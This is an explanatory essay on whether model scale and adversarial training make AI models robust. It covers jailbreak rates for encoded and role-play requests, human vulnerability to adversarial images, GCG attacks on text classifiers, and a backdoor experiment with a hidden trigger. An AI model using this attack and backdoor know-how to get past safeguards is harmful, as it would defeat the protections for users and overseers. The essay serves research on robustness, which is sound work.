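Mismatched generalisation is closer to underspecification, because safety training leaves out many forms of text that the model can read. In tests from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand requests written in a common text encoding, so 91% of its answers were unclear and 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. But GPT-4 did better against one popular role-play disguise, giving harmful answers to 75% of requests, compared with 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

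Those two models differ in more than size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, but it does show how a new ability can create a new way to attack a model. The number of possible attacks can also grow faster than the number of abilities, because attackers can combine disguises. Attackers can use 10 disguises one, two or three at a time in 175 ways, and 20 disguises in 1,350 ways. Not every combination will work, but safety training would have to generalise to most of them. In *Jailbroken*, combined disguises were among the most effective attacks.

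The researchers could not inspect the training of these models, so their evidence is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as poorly understood, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to explain why combined attacks get past defences that stop each attack alone. The account remains in use, but no experiment on a large commercial model has shown that changing the specification as it suggests removes the failures.

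### Is filling in the gaps an ability?

One objection is that every specification is incomplete and competent people fill in the rest. Nobody has to tell a new employee who sorts photographs that faint static doesn't turn a dog into a cat. If a model needs to be told, it seems to lack an ability the employee has. Premise 2 would then be right after all, and larger models should improve as they get better at working out what people mean.

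The objection is weak for a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10. The employee has spent years looking at animals, while the classifier has only small pictures and labels, and training on those labels rewards it for using the fragile patterns. However capable it was, it could not infer that people object to those patterns, because nothing in its data indicates that they do.

This argument is stronger for large language models, which have read a great deal about what people want and can often explain why a disguised request is harmful. But a model can know what developers want and still not act on it. In the Codex experiment, telling the models to write correct code despite buggy examples helped only a little, even though the instruction explicitly supplied the missing part of the specification. The network trained on black and white images is a clearer example, since it already had the right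 boundary and lost it because further training rewarded matching the wrong labels.

Even if filling in gaps is a competence, the experiments without adversarial training show that it doesn't grow reliably with size, at least in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Defending premise 2 with this objection therefore means giving up premise 1, the claim that competence failures shrink with scale by default.

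Adversarial training can test whether these errors come from a wrong specification of the task, because it adds the requirement that certain changes to the input must not affect the output. If robustness then rises steadily with model size, the missing requirement was a large part of the problem. If large models remain easy to fool even with the kind of attack they were trained on, they must lack something else as well.

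## How easily humans are misled by adversarial inputs

One reply to the argument from adversarial examples was that models will become robust once they are general enough. Humans are the obvious test case. If people are hard to mislead on purpose, generality may bring robustness, but if they are easy to mislead, a much more general model could remain just as exposed.

An altered image counts as an adversarial example only if its correct label stays the same. In image research, the correct label is usually whatever people say it is. By that standard no alteration could fool people, because any change in their answers would also change the correct label. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, avoided this problem by treating the original photograph's label as correct and keeping the changes small enough that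 people with unlimited time would generally still agree with it.

### A glimpse of a photograph

Elsayed and colleagues could not compute gradients through a brain, so they relied on the fact that an image altered to fool several networks often fools another. They took ten image classifiers, gave each an extra layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does, and searched for changes that fooled all ten. They altered each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Then 38 people saw each photograph for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

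As a control, the researchers turned the computed change upside down before adding it to the photograph, so that it disturbed the picture just as much but no longer lined up with its contents. Each person sorted images from one or more of three pairs of classes, which gave 91 comparisons. People did worse on attacked images than on clean ones in 69 comparisons, and worse on attacked images than on controls in 61. Chance would give about 45 in each case.

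In another condition, neither available answer was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the attacker's choice more than half the time for all three pairs, so the changes did more than make the picture harder to see.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same group sizes, probably on the same data. Errors were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control. Another 50 people sorted cats and dogs without a time limit and got 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of controls wrong. The researchers acknowledge that some of this effect may come from changes that hide important parts of the picture.

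Elsayed and colleagues suggested two reasons why people with enough time were generally not fooled. The brain has many feedback connections that the attacked networks lack, and these may make slow, careful vision robust. Alternatively, slow vision may be just as vulnerable, but to different images that attacks on networks without feedback don't find. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because surviving a weak attack doesn't prove robustness in people any more than it does in models.

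### Small changes and no hurry

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, on 1,174 people in three experiments. Each person saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In one experiment the photograph showed neither of the classes it was altered towards. For example, both versions might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People's choices shifted when the question changed from cats to trucks, so they were not simply picking the more distorted picture.

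People's bias toward the expected picture was reliable but small, between 3 and 7 percentage points above chance when averaged over the sizes of change. At 2 steps, people in the omelette-type experiment chose the expected picture 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Assuming that people and the network guess at random when they miss the signal, it determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. People also made few errors when naming a single attacked picture, even at 16 steps. They are evidently sensitive to some of the patterns that fool networks, but choosing which of two omelettes looks more like a cat is not a classification error.

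In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments asking 1,800 people to work out how a machine had labelled strange images. In the first, people saw 48 computer-made patterns that a network had taken for things like bagels and pinwheels. Given the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement fell to near chance once the choice of images and answers was controlled. Zhou and Firestone doubted that it would extend to tiny changes spread over every pixel. Even if the agreement were strong, it would show only that people can see why a network might say "bagel", not that they believe they are looking at one.

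### Images made with robust networks

The largest effects come from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed 119 people attacked photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. They limited the size of each change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 colour values. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale. The largest change in the main tests was 30, equivalent to changing every value by about 20 of 255 steps.

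Image changes computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the changes were computed on an adversarially trained network, people misidentified the original animal about 90% of the time. When those changes targeted a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect. People made much the same errors at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste does not explain the result.

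Non-robust features may explain the difference. An attacker can fool an ordinary network by changing only those features, but to fool an adversarially trained network, the attacker has to change something closer to what people look at.

These images may no longer show the original animal. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which changes with an L2 norm above about 20 could fool people by pasting in another object. If most people see a turtle in an altered photograph of a dog, the photograph may have become a poor picture of a turtle. Gaziv and colleagues gave no participant unlimited time to look, so their study cannot show how many of the images are adversarial examples for people and how many now have a different correct label.

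### What a monkey's neurons do

Guo and colleagues looked for the same weakness in the brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They built a network to predict how each site responds to a picture, then made adversarial images against that network and showed them to the monkey. They retrained the network on the monkey's responses and repeated the cycle over six days.

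The neural sites were about ten times less sensitive to attack than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Their true sensitivity can only be higher, because the attacks relied on an imperfect copy of the sites. After a change of length 10, images from a site's least preferred category produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for images from its most preferred category. Even a change of length 1 had a measurable effect on the sites, although 50 people who tried to spot such changes were right only 51% of the time, barely better than guessing.

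An error at a single site does not show that the whole animal would be misled, though. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct such errors by combining many neurons, or that primate vision may be less robust than people assume. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) later gave some support to the first idea. Networks trained to match activity recorded in human visual areas became harder to attack, and matching later areas helped more. Networks matched to random signals, or to responses to the wrong images, gained less. Activity across a whole area therefore seems to carry information that helps networks resist attacks, even if single sites are easy to disturb.

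### What "human-level" would mean

Robust image classifiers are usually judged against people, and Bartoldson and colleagues tried to measure how well people do on attacked images. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled those attacked images. The three people matched the original label on about 64% of them on average, and GPT-4 matched it on 44%.

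The researchers assumed that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, which gives an overall human accuracy of 90.46%. They counted 727 images as invalid, meaning that at most one of the four labellers gave the original label and none did so with high confidence. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, and most labellers made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

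| Images counted | Best network | People (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 valid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Invalid images therefore make the benchmark unfair to both people and the network, but they do not explain why the network scores lower, because the gap is about 17 points with or without them.

Attacks do not cause all the human errors either. The three people did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the same images before the attack. They misread 11% to 15% of the unaltered pictures, depending on whether the 25% is a difference in percentage points or a proportion. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and some are hard to read. Of the 9.5 points that people lose, they would probably lose 3 or 4 even without an attack.

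The 90% is a rough estimate because it comes from three labellers, all from the research team. But *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar result with a lecture audience, who saw two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the network had.

The 90% human score depends on which network was attacked, because a different network would have produced different images. The results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that attacks on more robust networks mislead people more, so the human score may well fall as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues also note that people had an advantage, because the attacker was trying to fool the network and not them.

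A fairer comparison would show the same images to people and to a network that the attacker had not targeted. Gaziv and colleagues did this with a second network, trained in the same way as the one they attacked. The changes to the images had to be about twice as large for people to make as many errors as this second network. By that measure, models are much closer to human-level robustness than the table suggests, at least for images of nine kinds of animal shown for a fifth of a second.

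### Attacks on judgement

Most attempts to mislead people target their decisions rather than their eyesight. Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues both suggest that a politician's photograph might be altered to make the person look more trustworthy. Neither group tested this, and shifting people's answers towards "cat" doesn't prove that they can be shifted towards "trustworthy". If the 2-point bias carried over to a million otherwise even choices, it would change about 20,000 of them. But real choices are seldom so evenly balanced, and any other reason to prefer one option would probably outweigh an effect of this size.

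Persuasion differs from an adversarial example because the correct answer may change, or there may not be one. If a charity's letter convinces someone to donate by explaining what the money will do, that person has responded sensibly to a reason. If the letter comes from a swindler pretending to run the charity, the correct answer is still not to send money, so the letter works much like an adversarial example. Counting donations would score both letters as successes. The success rate of a human or machine persuader therefore does not measure how easily people are fooled unless someone also checks whether they would stand by their decisions once they knew all the facts.

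Some attacks can mislead people's judgement without using an argument. A shop could record thousands of customers' choices, train a model to predict them, and use the model to find the product order that gets customers to buy the most overpriced item. The shop would be applying to decisions the method that Guo and colleagues used on the monkey. Reordering the products doesn't change the customers' interests, so a purchase they would regret with full information is an error in the same sense as a misread photograph.

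### Is robustness separate from intelligence?

Hurried people make more mistakes on adversarially altered images, and intelligent people fall for frauds. General intelligence therefore does not guarantee robustness, and the human case does not support forecasts that adversarial errors will vanish once models become general enough.

People are much harder to fool than ordinary networks. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, images made with one ordinary network readily fooled a second one but left people almost unaffected. Intelligence could explain this advantage, so the claim that robustness and intelligence are unrelated goes too far.

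Human robustness may also come from the visual system itself. People have little time to reason when they tell a frog from a turtle in 200 milliseconds, and the monkey's neurons were already about as hard to disturb as units in adversarially trained networks. Camouflage and mimicry have put animals under something like adversarial training for a very long time, since predators and prey do better when other animals misperceive them. The idea that this made human vision robust is speculative, and Gaziv and colleagues explicitly do not claim it. If it is right, human robustness fits the restricted form of premise 1, in which scale improves only the abilities that training rewards.

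### Nobody can compute gradients through a brain

A second, more reassuring inference is that people might have weaknesses as bad as a network's but are still robust enough in practice, because an attacker cannot read the brain's parameters or try thousands of inputs on the same person.

The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because attacks have worked without access to the brain, though they were slower and weaker. Gaziv and colleagues needed no access to anyone's brain, and no data about people, to make their images. An attacker who can collect data does better. In the monkey experiment, the training data for the copied network grew from 20,000 to 100,000 samples between the second and sixth days, and the effect of the smallest attacks grew 2.7-fold.

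There is also a mathematical reason to suspect that better attacks would find more errors. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people withstand random noise up to a length of 30. If noise of that length misled a person on even one in a million noisy copies of an image, then by the earlier calculation about noise, at least half the copies would lie within about 0.36 of an error, or 1.2% of the noise's length. That is a smaller change than people could detect in the experiment of Guo and colleagues. However, the calculation assumes that the image alone determines the answer. People also err because their attention lapses, and an attacker cannot aim at a lapse, so the true distance could be much larger.

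The stronger part of the argument is that people limit retries. Suppose each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success. Someone who becomes suspicious after 5 attempts has about a 5% chance of being misled, while a system that accepts 500 attempts without noticing has a more than 99% chance. Much of the difference between a person and a chatbot could come from this limit, even if both were equally easy to fool on a single try.

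But a limit on how many attempts an attacker can make against one person does not protect a population. A swindler who cannot send one person a thousand letters can send one letter each to a million people, and if it works on one in a thousand, it will fool a thousand of them. An attacker targeting a network does not need to spread the attempts around, because copies of a model share the same weaknesses and an input that fools one will generally fool the rest. People differ from one another, which should make an attack found on one person less useful against the next, but how much less is unknown. Gaziv and colleagues list as an open question which of the small changes that alter what people see work on everyone and which are specific to one person.

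## Whether adversarial training makes robustness improve with scale

Evolving among predators and prey may have trained animal vision to withstand deception, and adversarial training deliberately does something similar to a network. If the restricted form of premise 1 is right, model size should start to affect robustness once training rewards a model for withstanding attacks.

### How the training works on images

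Adversarial training alternates between the attacker's side and the defender's side of the formula by Mądry and colleagues. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, reduce the many published versions to one general procedure. For each batch of labelled images, it goes roughly like this:

1. Add a small random change to each image.
2. Keep the network's parameters fixed and change each image further, step by step, to raise the loss.
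3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images, using the original labels.
4. Take the next batch and attack the network afresh, because its parameters are now different.

The usual attack for step 2 is projected gradient descent, which repeats this update:

$$x^{t+1}=\text{proj}_S\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps. The gradient ∇ gives the slope of the loss for each colour value, and "sign" keeps only its direction, so every value moves by the same amount α (alpha). The projection pulls back any value past the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 under a limit of 8/255. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original image and the random change moves it to 103. If higher values raise the loss, the next steps take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to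 108.

A single large step takes less computation, but models can learn to exploit the attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet and made models more robust to single-step attacks. They also found an effect they call label leaking, where trained models did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones. The attack used the correct label to compute its change to each image, so the models learned to infer the label from the change.

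The loss in step 3 often has two parts. Bartoldson and colleagues use a version known as TRADES:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\cdot\max_{\delta\in S}\text{KL}\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The left part rewards the correct answer on the original image. KL measures how much the network's class probabilities differ between the original and altered images, so the right part rewards giving the same answer to both. The weight β (beta) sets the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues set it to 5.

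Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training. Each attack step runs the network once forwards and once backwards, as an ordinary training step does. The factor is nine rather than eleven probably because an attack needs slopes only for the image and can skip some of the arithmetic for the parameters. Adversarial training also needs far more images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so researchers add synthetic ones from image generators. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues was trained on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

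### Slow gains on CIFAR-10

Under the 8/255 limit, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% in the work of Mądry and colleagues to 71% in 2023. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied how much longer more computing power could keep raising that figure. They trained 320 classifiers with 36 to 266 million parameters, varying the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the training data included a million synthetic images. They then fitted a power law to the best classifiers at each level of computation, in which robust accuracy grows as the number of operations raised to some exponent.

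The exponent was 0.01, so ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. That would raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 71% to 72.7%. Because the paper rounds the exponent to two decimals, the gain could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points. The electricity bill grows almost in proportion to the computation.

This exponent reflects more than scale, because the operations count includes everything the researchers varied. A run with ten attack steps per image counts as more computation than a run with one step, even if the network and dataset are the same size. The researchers' breakdown by ingredient is more useful. Without synthetic images, robustness depended heavily on the choice of loss and on averaging parameters during training. When synthetic images were added, those choices mattered less and network size mattered more. A bigger network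 evidently helps only if it has enough data to learn from.

### A scaling law with a floor

Bartoldson and colleagues separated network size from data. They trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of three terms:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+q)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+q)^{\varepsilon}$$

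- The first term is the loss that a larger network removes. N is the number of parameters, and the term shrinks towards zero as N grows.
- The middle term is the loss that more training images remove. D is the number of images, and q measures how much the synthetic pictures differ from real ones, with 0 for no difference. Poor pictures make this term larger.
- The last term is a floor that neither N nor D can lower. Better pictures lower it, but only as far as E.

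The researchers estimated the constants A, B, E and the exponents from their runs (α and β here are unrelated to the attack step and the TRADES weight). They first fitted all but ζ and ε to 40 runs on images from their best generator, then fitted ζ and ε using images from three worse generators. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two other sets of images that were not used in the fitting.

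The floor accounts for most of the loss that remains:

| Synthetic images | Predicted loss after 10²⁵ operations | Predicted loss with unlimited size and data |
|---|---|---|
| One of the best generators (q = 1.76) | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Perfect images (q = 0) | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Increasing compute from 10²⁵ operations to infinity lowers the loss by 0.05, and using perfect images lowers it by 0.08. In a more complicated version of the formula, the two reductions are about equal. In both versions, the loss stays around 0.5 even with infinite compute and perfect images.

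The formula implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network with 79 million parameters and the same training budget then reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point higher. With a bigger budget, the researchers set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% ordinary accuracy, so the attack turned about 21% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

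The floor corresponds to a plateau in accuracy near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues also put human accuracy at about 90%. They estimate that reaching it, even with an unlimited supply of perfect CIFAR-10 images, would take around 10³⁰ operations, about 25 million times the compute used to train Llama 7B. That is 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. By the formula's exponents, the most efficient way to use a billion times as much compute as they did would be to train a network about 20,000 times larger on about 50,000 times as many images. Classifying small images into ten classes would then use a network with trillions of parameters, trained on tens of trillions of images.

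The number shouldn't be taken too literally, since it lies nine orders of magnitude beyond anything the researchers trained. They also fitted the floor to one network design, one loss and one method of attack during training, so a better combination could have a lower floor. They conclude that the field needs more efficient algorithms and better architectures instead of simply scaling up current methods. The agreement between the plateau and the human score is striking, but it may be partly luck because the human score is a rough estimate.

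Researchers have since applied adversarial training to larger image models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests several adversarially trained image encoders, including the large AdvXL family, in a chatbot that uses them to process pictures. These encoders differ in training method as well as size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

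### Rounds of attack and training for text

Attacking text means searching through possible tokens, which takes longer than adjusting an image's colour values. Howe and colleagues therefore don't attack every training example. They start with the classifiers they had already fine-tuned for spam detection and the other tasks, then train them in rounds.

In each round they attack 200 texts from the training data, using the current version of the model, and add the results to a growing pool. They train the model on 1,000 texts drawn from that pool and from 20,000 ordinary examples, save a copy, and start again. At most 800 of the 1,000 are attacked texts:

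| Round | Attacked texts in the pool | Attacked texts used | Ordinary texts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

From round 5 on, sampling favours recent attacked texts that the model still handles badly. The attack also gets stronger, from 8 steps of GCG at the start to 64 at the end, because a model soon learns to resist an attack of fixed strength. The attack would then stop producing new examples to train on.

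Nearly all the computation in adversarial training goes into searching for attacks. The researchers roughly estimate that one GCG step takes as much computation as training on about 44 texts, because each step tries 128 candidate endings. If no search stops early, attacking 200 texts for 8 steps takes about 70 times as much computation as the training that follows, and attacking them for 64 steps takes about 560 times as much. The researchers note that other methods, which search for changes to a model's internal activity instead of the text, find attacked examples with less computation.

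Adversarial training works well against the kind of attack used in training. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, even though the attack ran for 128 steps in testing, twice as many as any attack in training. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or went up, whereas the best robust image classifier lost about 6 points of accuracy.

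The number of attacked examples alone probably doesn't explain this. *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (2023) describes an early attempt to harden a large model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its answers. One model searched for text that would make another get simple sums wrong, and training then penalised the second model for those errors. Adding more attacked examples hardly changed the results on attacks held back for testing, and training on 30,000 instead of 2,000 mostly delayed the signs of overfitting. Those examples all came from a search against the model before this training, while Howe and colleagues searched again in every round, after the model had adapted.

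### What size adds to the training

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round uses more on a larger model. Howe and colleagues describe larger models as more sample-efficient and less compute-efficient.

Larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training in large part because they start out more robust. Where a larger Pythia model was harder to attack before the training, it stayed harder to attack throughout. The gap didn't grow, because small and large models improved at similar rates. Size made less difference among the Qwen2.5 models, both before and after the training.

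Spam is the exception that best fits the prediction, since some larger Pythia models had been easier to attack than smaller ones on this task. Howe and colleagues gave each model adversarial training that used 0.001% of the computation in its original training. Because all Pythia models were trained on the same text, this share covers roughly the same amount of attacking and training at every size. Before adversarial training, an attack using a millionth of the original computation succeeded half the time. Afterward, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, and larger models were harder to attack than smaller ones.

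Experiments on text partially support the restricted premise. Adversarial training made models of all sizes much more robust, and it made larger models more robust than smaller ones on a task where size had not helped before. But larger models did not learn to resist attacks visibly faster, although a strong version of the premise predicts they would. At every size tested, an attacker could keep up with a doubling of training compute by less than doubling their own compute.

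### Attacks the training did not include

Because developers rarely know in advance which attacks a model will face, Howe and colleagues trained models on one attack and tested them on another.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Resistance carried over | Resistance carried over |
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker attack | Carried over | Carried over, about as well |
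| Random endings | GCG | Attack success fell from above 95% to below 75% | Gained less |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG, 90% of the way through | Improved slowly or stopped improving | Kept most of their resistance |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the front | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |

The row on random endings is the only one where small models gain more than large ones. The researchers suspect that seeing many gibberish endings teaches a simple lesson, which is enough to lower a small model's attack success rate from nearly 100%. A large model that already resists half of the attacks needs something more sophisticated to improve further.

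Larger models clearly do better when the attack moves forward by only a tenth of the text, but even the largest did badly when the ten tokens went to the front. The front test was run only once per model because it takes much more compute. Howe and colleagues interpret the results as a curve, with larger models able to cope with attacks somewhat further from their training. If so, an attacker would only need to move a little further from a larger model's training.

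These results partly support the earlier suspicion that the models had only learned to ignore a suspicious ending. A model that judged an email only by its evidence for spam would classify it the same way wherever the extra tokens were placed. These models instead failed as they would if they had learned to distrust the last few words, although the large ones had evidently learned something a bit broader.

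The same idea may explain why attack success rates fell below 5% for text classifiers but remain at about 21% for image classifiers, even on the kind of attack they trained on. GCG leaves the original text intact and adds ten tokens, so a model can resist it by ignoring one part of its input. An image attack changes every colour value, so the model can't safely ignore any part of the picture. The comparison isn't exact, since the tasks and attacks differ greatly, but it suggests that low attack success rates on added text overstate how well adversarial training works. A harder test would let the attacker reword the email too.

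A missing specification explains the text models' errors better than the image classifiers'. The text models lacked a requirement, and adding it fixed most of their errors on that kind of attack. Image classifiers get the same sort of requirement in every training step and still fail often, and much more data and larger networks help only slowly. Missing instructions can't be the whole explanation for their failures unless the attack changed the image's correct label in most of the remaining errors, and by the earlier count of invalid images, it did so in only a little over a quarter.

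### How fast the cost grows with size

Howe and colleagues released the data from their training runs, and Canale (2026) used them in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* to work out how quickly the resources needed for robustness increase as models grow. Canale, the sole author, registered the analysis plan before examining any outcomes.

Canale counts all the computation used for attacks and training until 128 steps of GCG succeed at most 10% of the time. The model has to meet that target again at its next test, and its ordinary accuracy must stay within 2 points of its starting value. The total computation, B, follows a power law, B = a·N^α, where N is the number of parameters. If α is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times as much computation to make it robust. Since the original training of a Pythia model also scales this way, robustness would take up a constant share of the total computation.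 If α is below 1, the share shrinks as models grow.

| Task | Exponent α | 95% interval | Price of robustness for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

In the main analysis, on Spam, adversarial training compute fell from about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. A model ten times larger needed only about 38% as many training examples, but each example took more compute. This doesn't contradict Howe and colleagues, who called larger models less compute-efficient, because adversarial training compute rises with model size, but more slowly than the original training compute. Canale draws no conclusion for WordLength, because a stricter interval, which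 allows for the number of analyses, reaches 0.93.

The estimate held up when Canale changed the details. Targets of 5% and 20% gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, and weaker test attacks gave 0.50. But it has limits that matter more than these variations:

- The models go only up to 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than a modern chatbot.
- The training recipe changes with size. To spend similar amounts of computation, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest 5, with attacks that got stronger more slowly for the small ones. This probably makes small models look more expensive than they need be, and so makes the exponent too low.
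- The main analysis has only two runs per size. On the four smallest sizes, which share a recipe, the exponent is 0.25, but with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87 that rules out very little.
- The curve may bend upwards. Canale found signs that the price rises faster among larger models, though they fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Even within the interval for Spam, extrapolation gives a wide range. Protecting a model a hundred times larger would take 7 times as much compute at the lower end and 36 times as much at the upper end.

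All those exponents assume that the defender trains on the attack that the attacker will use. Canale also analysed models that were trained on random endings and then attacked with GCG. None of them got below the 10% target at any size or at any point in training, so there is no exponent to report. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%.

Canale's paper reports the same pattern for backdoors, another kind of hidden weakness. Canale trained Qwen2.5 chat models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to give a hostile reply whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. When half of the corrective training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour. When none contained it, the behaviour survived at four of the five sizes. A backdoor differs from an adversarial example because somebody trained the model to respond to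 the trigger, but the defender's problem is similar, and bigger models did not solve it by generalising from ordinary good behaviour.

### A proof that bigger is safer

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue from theory that size brings robustness, and their argument does not involve adversarial training at all. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Their model is a drastically simplified language model with a single layer, trained in the ordinary way to predict numbers from a weighted sum of inputs. The attacker doesn't alter an input either. Instead, the attacker shifts the whole distribution of tasks by some distance, written ρ (rho), and the model has to do well on the worst distribution within that distance. Their result is an upper limit on the error:

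$$\text{worst-case error}\ \le\ \text{ordinary error}+C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{n}}+\text{small terms}$$

Here d is the number of inputs in the sum, n is the number of examples in the prompt, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The width of an attention head, m, stands in for model size. An attention head is a unit that combines information from different parts of a prompt. If m quadruples, the term with C₁ halves. According to the paper, the shift a model can tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of m, so a head four times as wide would tolerate about twice the shift.

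The weak point is how m enters the formula. An earlier step of the proof establishes that the trained model does exactly what ridge regression does, a standard statistical method for fitting a weighted sum. The formula for ridge regression doesn't contain m, so two models with heads of different widths would make identical predictions, and an attacker would hurt them equally. The dependence on m comes from a later scaling assumption about how sensitive the model is to changes in the task. The researchers checked key derivations with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical steps, but it can't check whether an assumption is true of real models.

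Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They flipped the labels on some of the examples in a prompt and recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which the model's accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 3-billion-parameter model (0.57 against 0.60).

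This is hard to interpret as robustness for two reasons. First, a model that starts at 95% accuracy can lose 25 points before it falls below the 70% threshold, while one that starts at 75% can lose only 5, so more capable models tend to score higher. The measure had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on unaltered prompts. Second, a model that still answers correctly when most of the labels are wrong can't be learning the labels from the examples. It must be relying on what it already knew, which is sensible but has little to do with the theory. The paper also gives 0.5 as the highest share of flipped labels it tested, which is hard to reconcile with scores above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues present the test as a qualitative check and name real adversarial prompts as a challenge for later work.

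### Why figures for commercial chatbots don't isolate scale

Developers of commercial models have far more computing power than any of these research groups, but their products probably can't show the effect of adversarial training alone. Howe and colleagues call adversarial training an industry-standard approach, but they expect that leading developers also use other defences, such as separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The success rate of a jailbreak or prompt injection against such a product would measure the combined effect of these defences.

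Suppose an attack gets past a chatbot's safety training half the time, and a filter catches 90% of the resulting harmful answers. The attack then succeeds 5% of the time. The developer later releases a larger model, whose safety training the attack gets past 60% of the time, with a filter that catches 95%. The published success rate drops to 3%, although the model itself has become easier to attack. Developers can also train each new model on attacks that worked against the last one, so a newer model may score better because it was trained on more known attacks rather than because it is larger.

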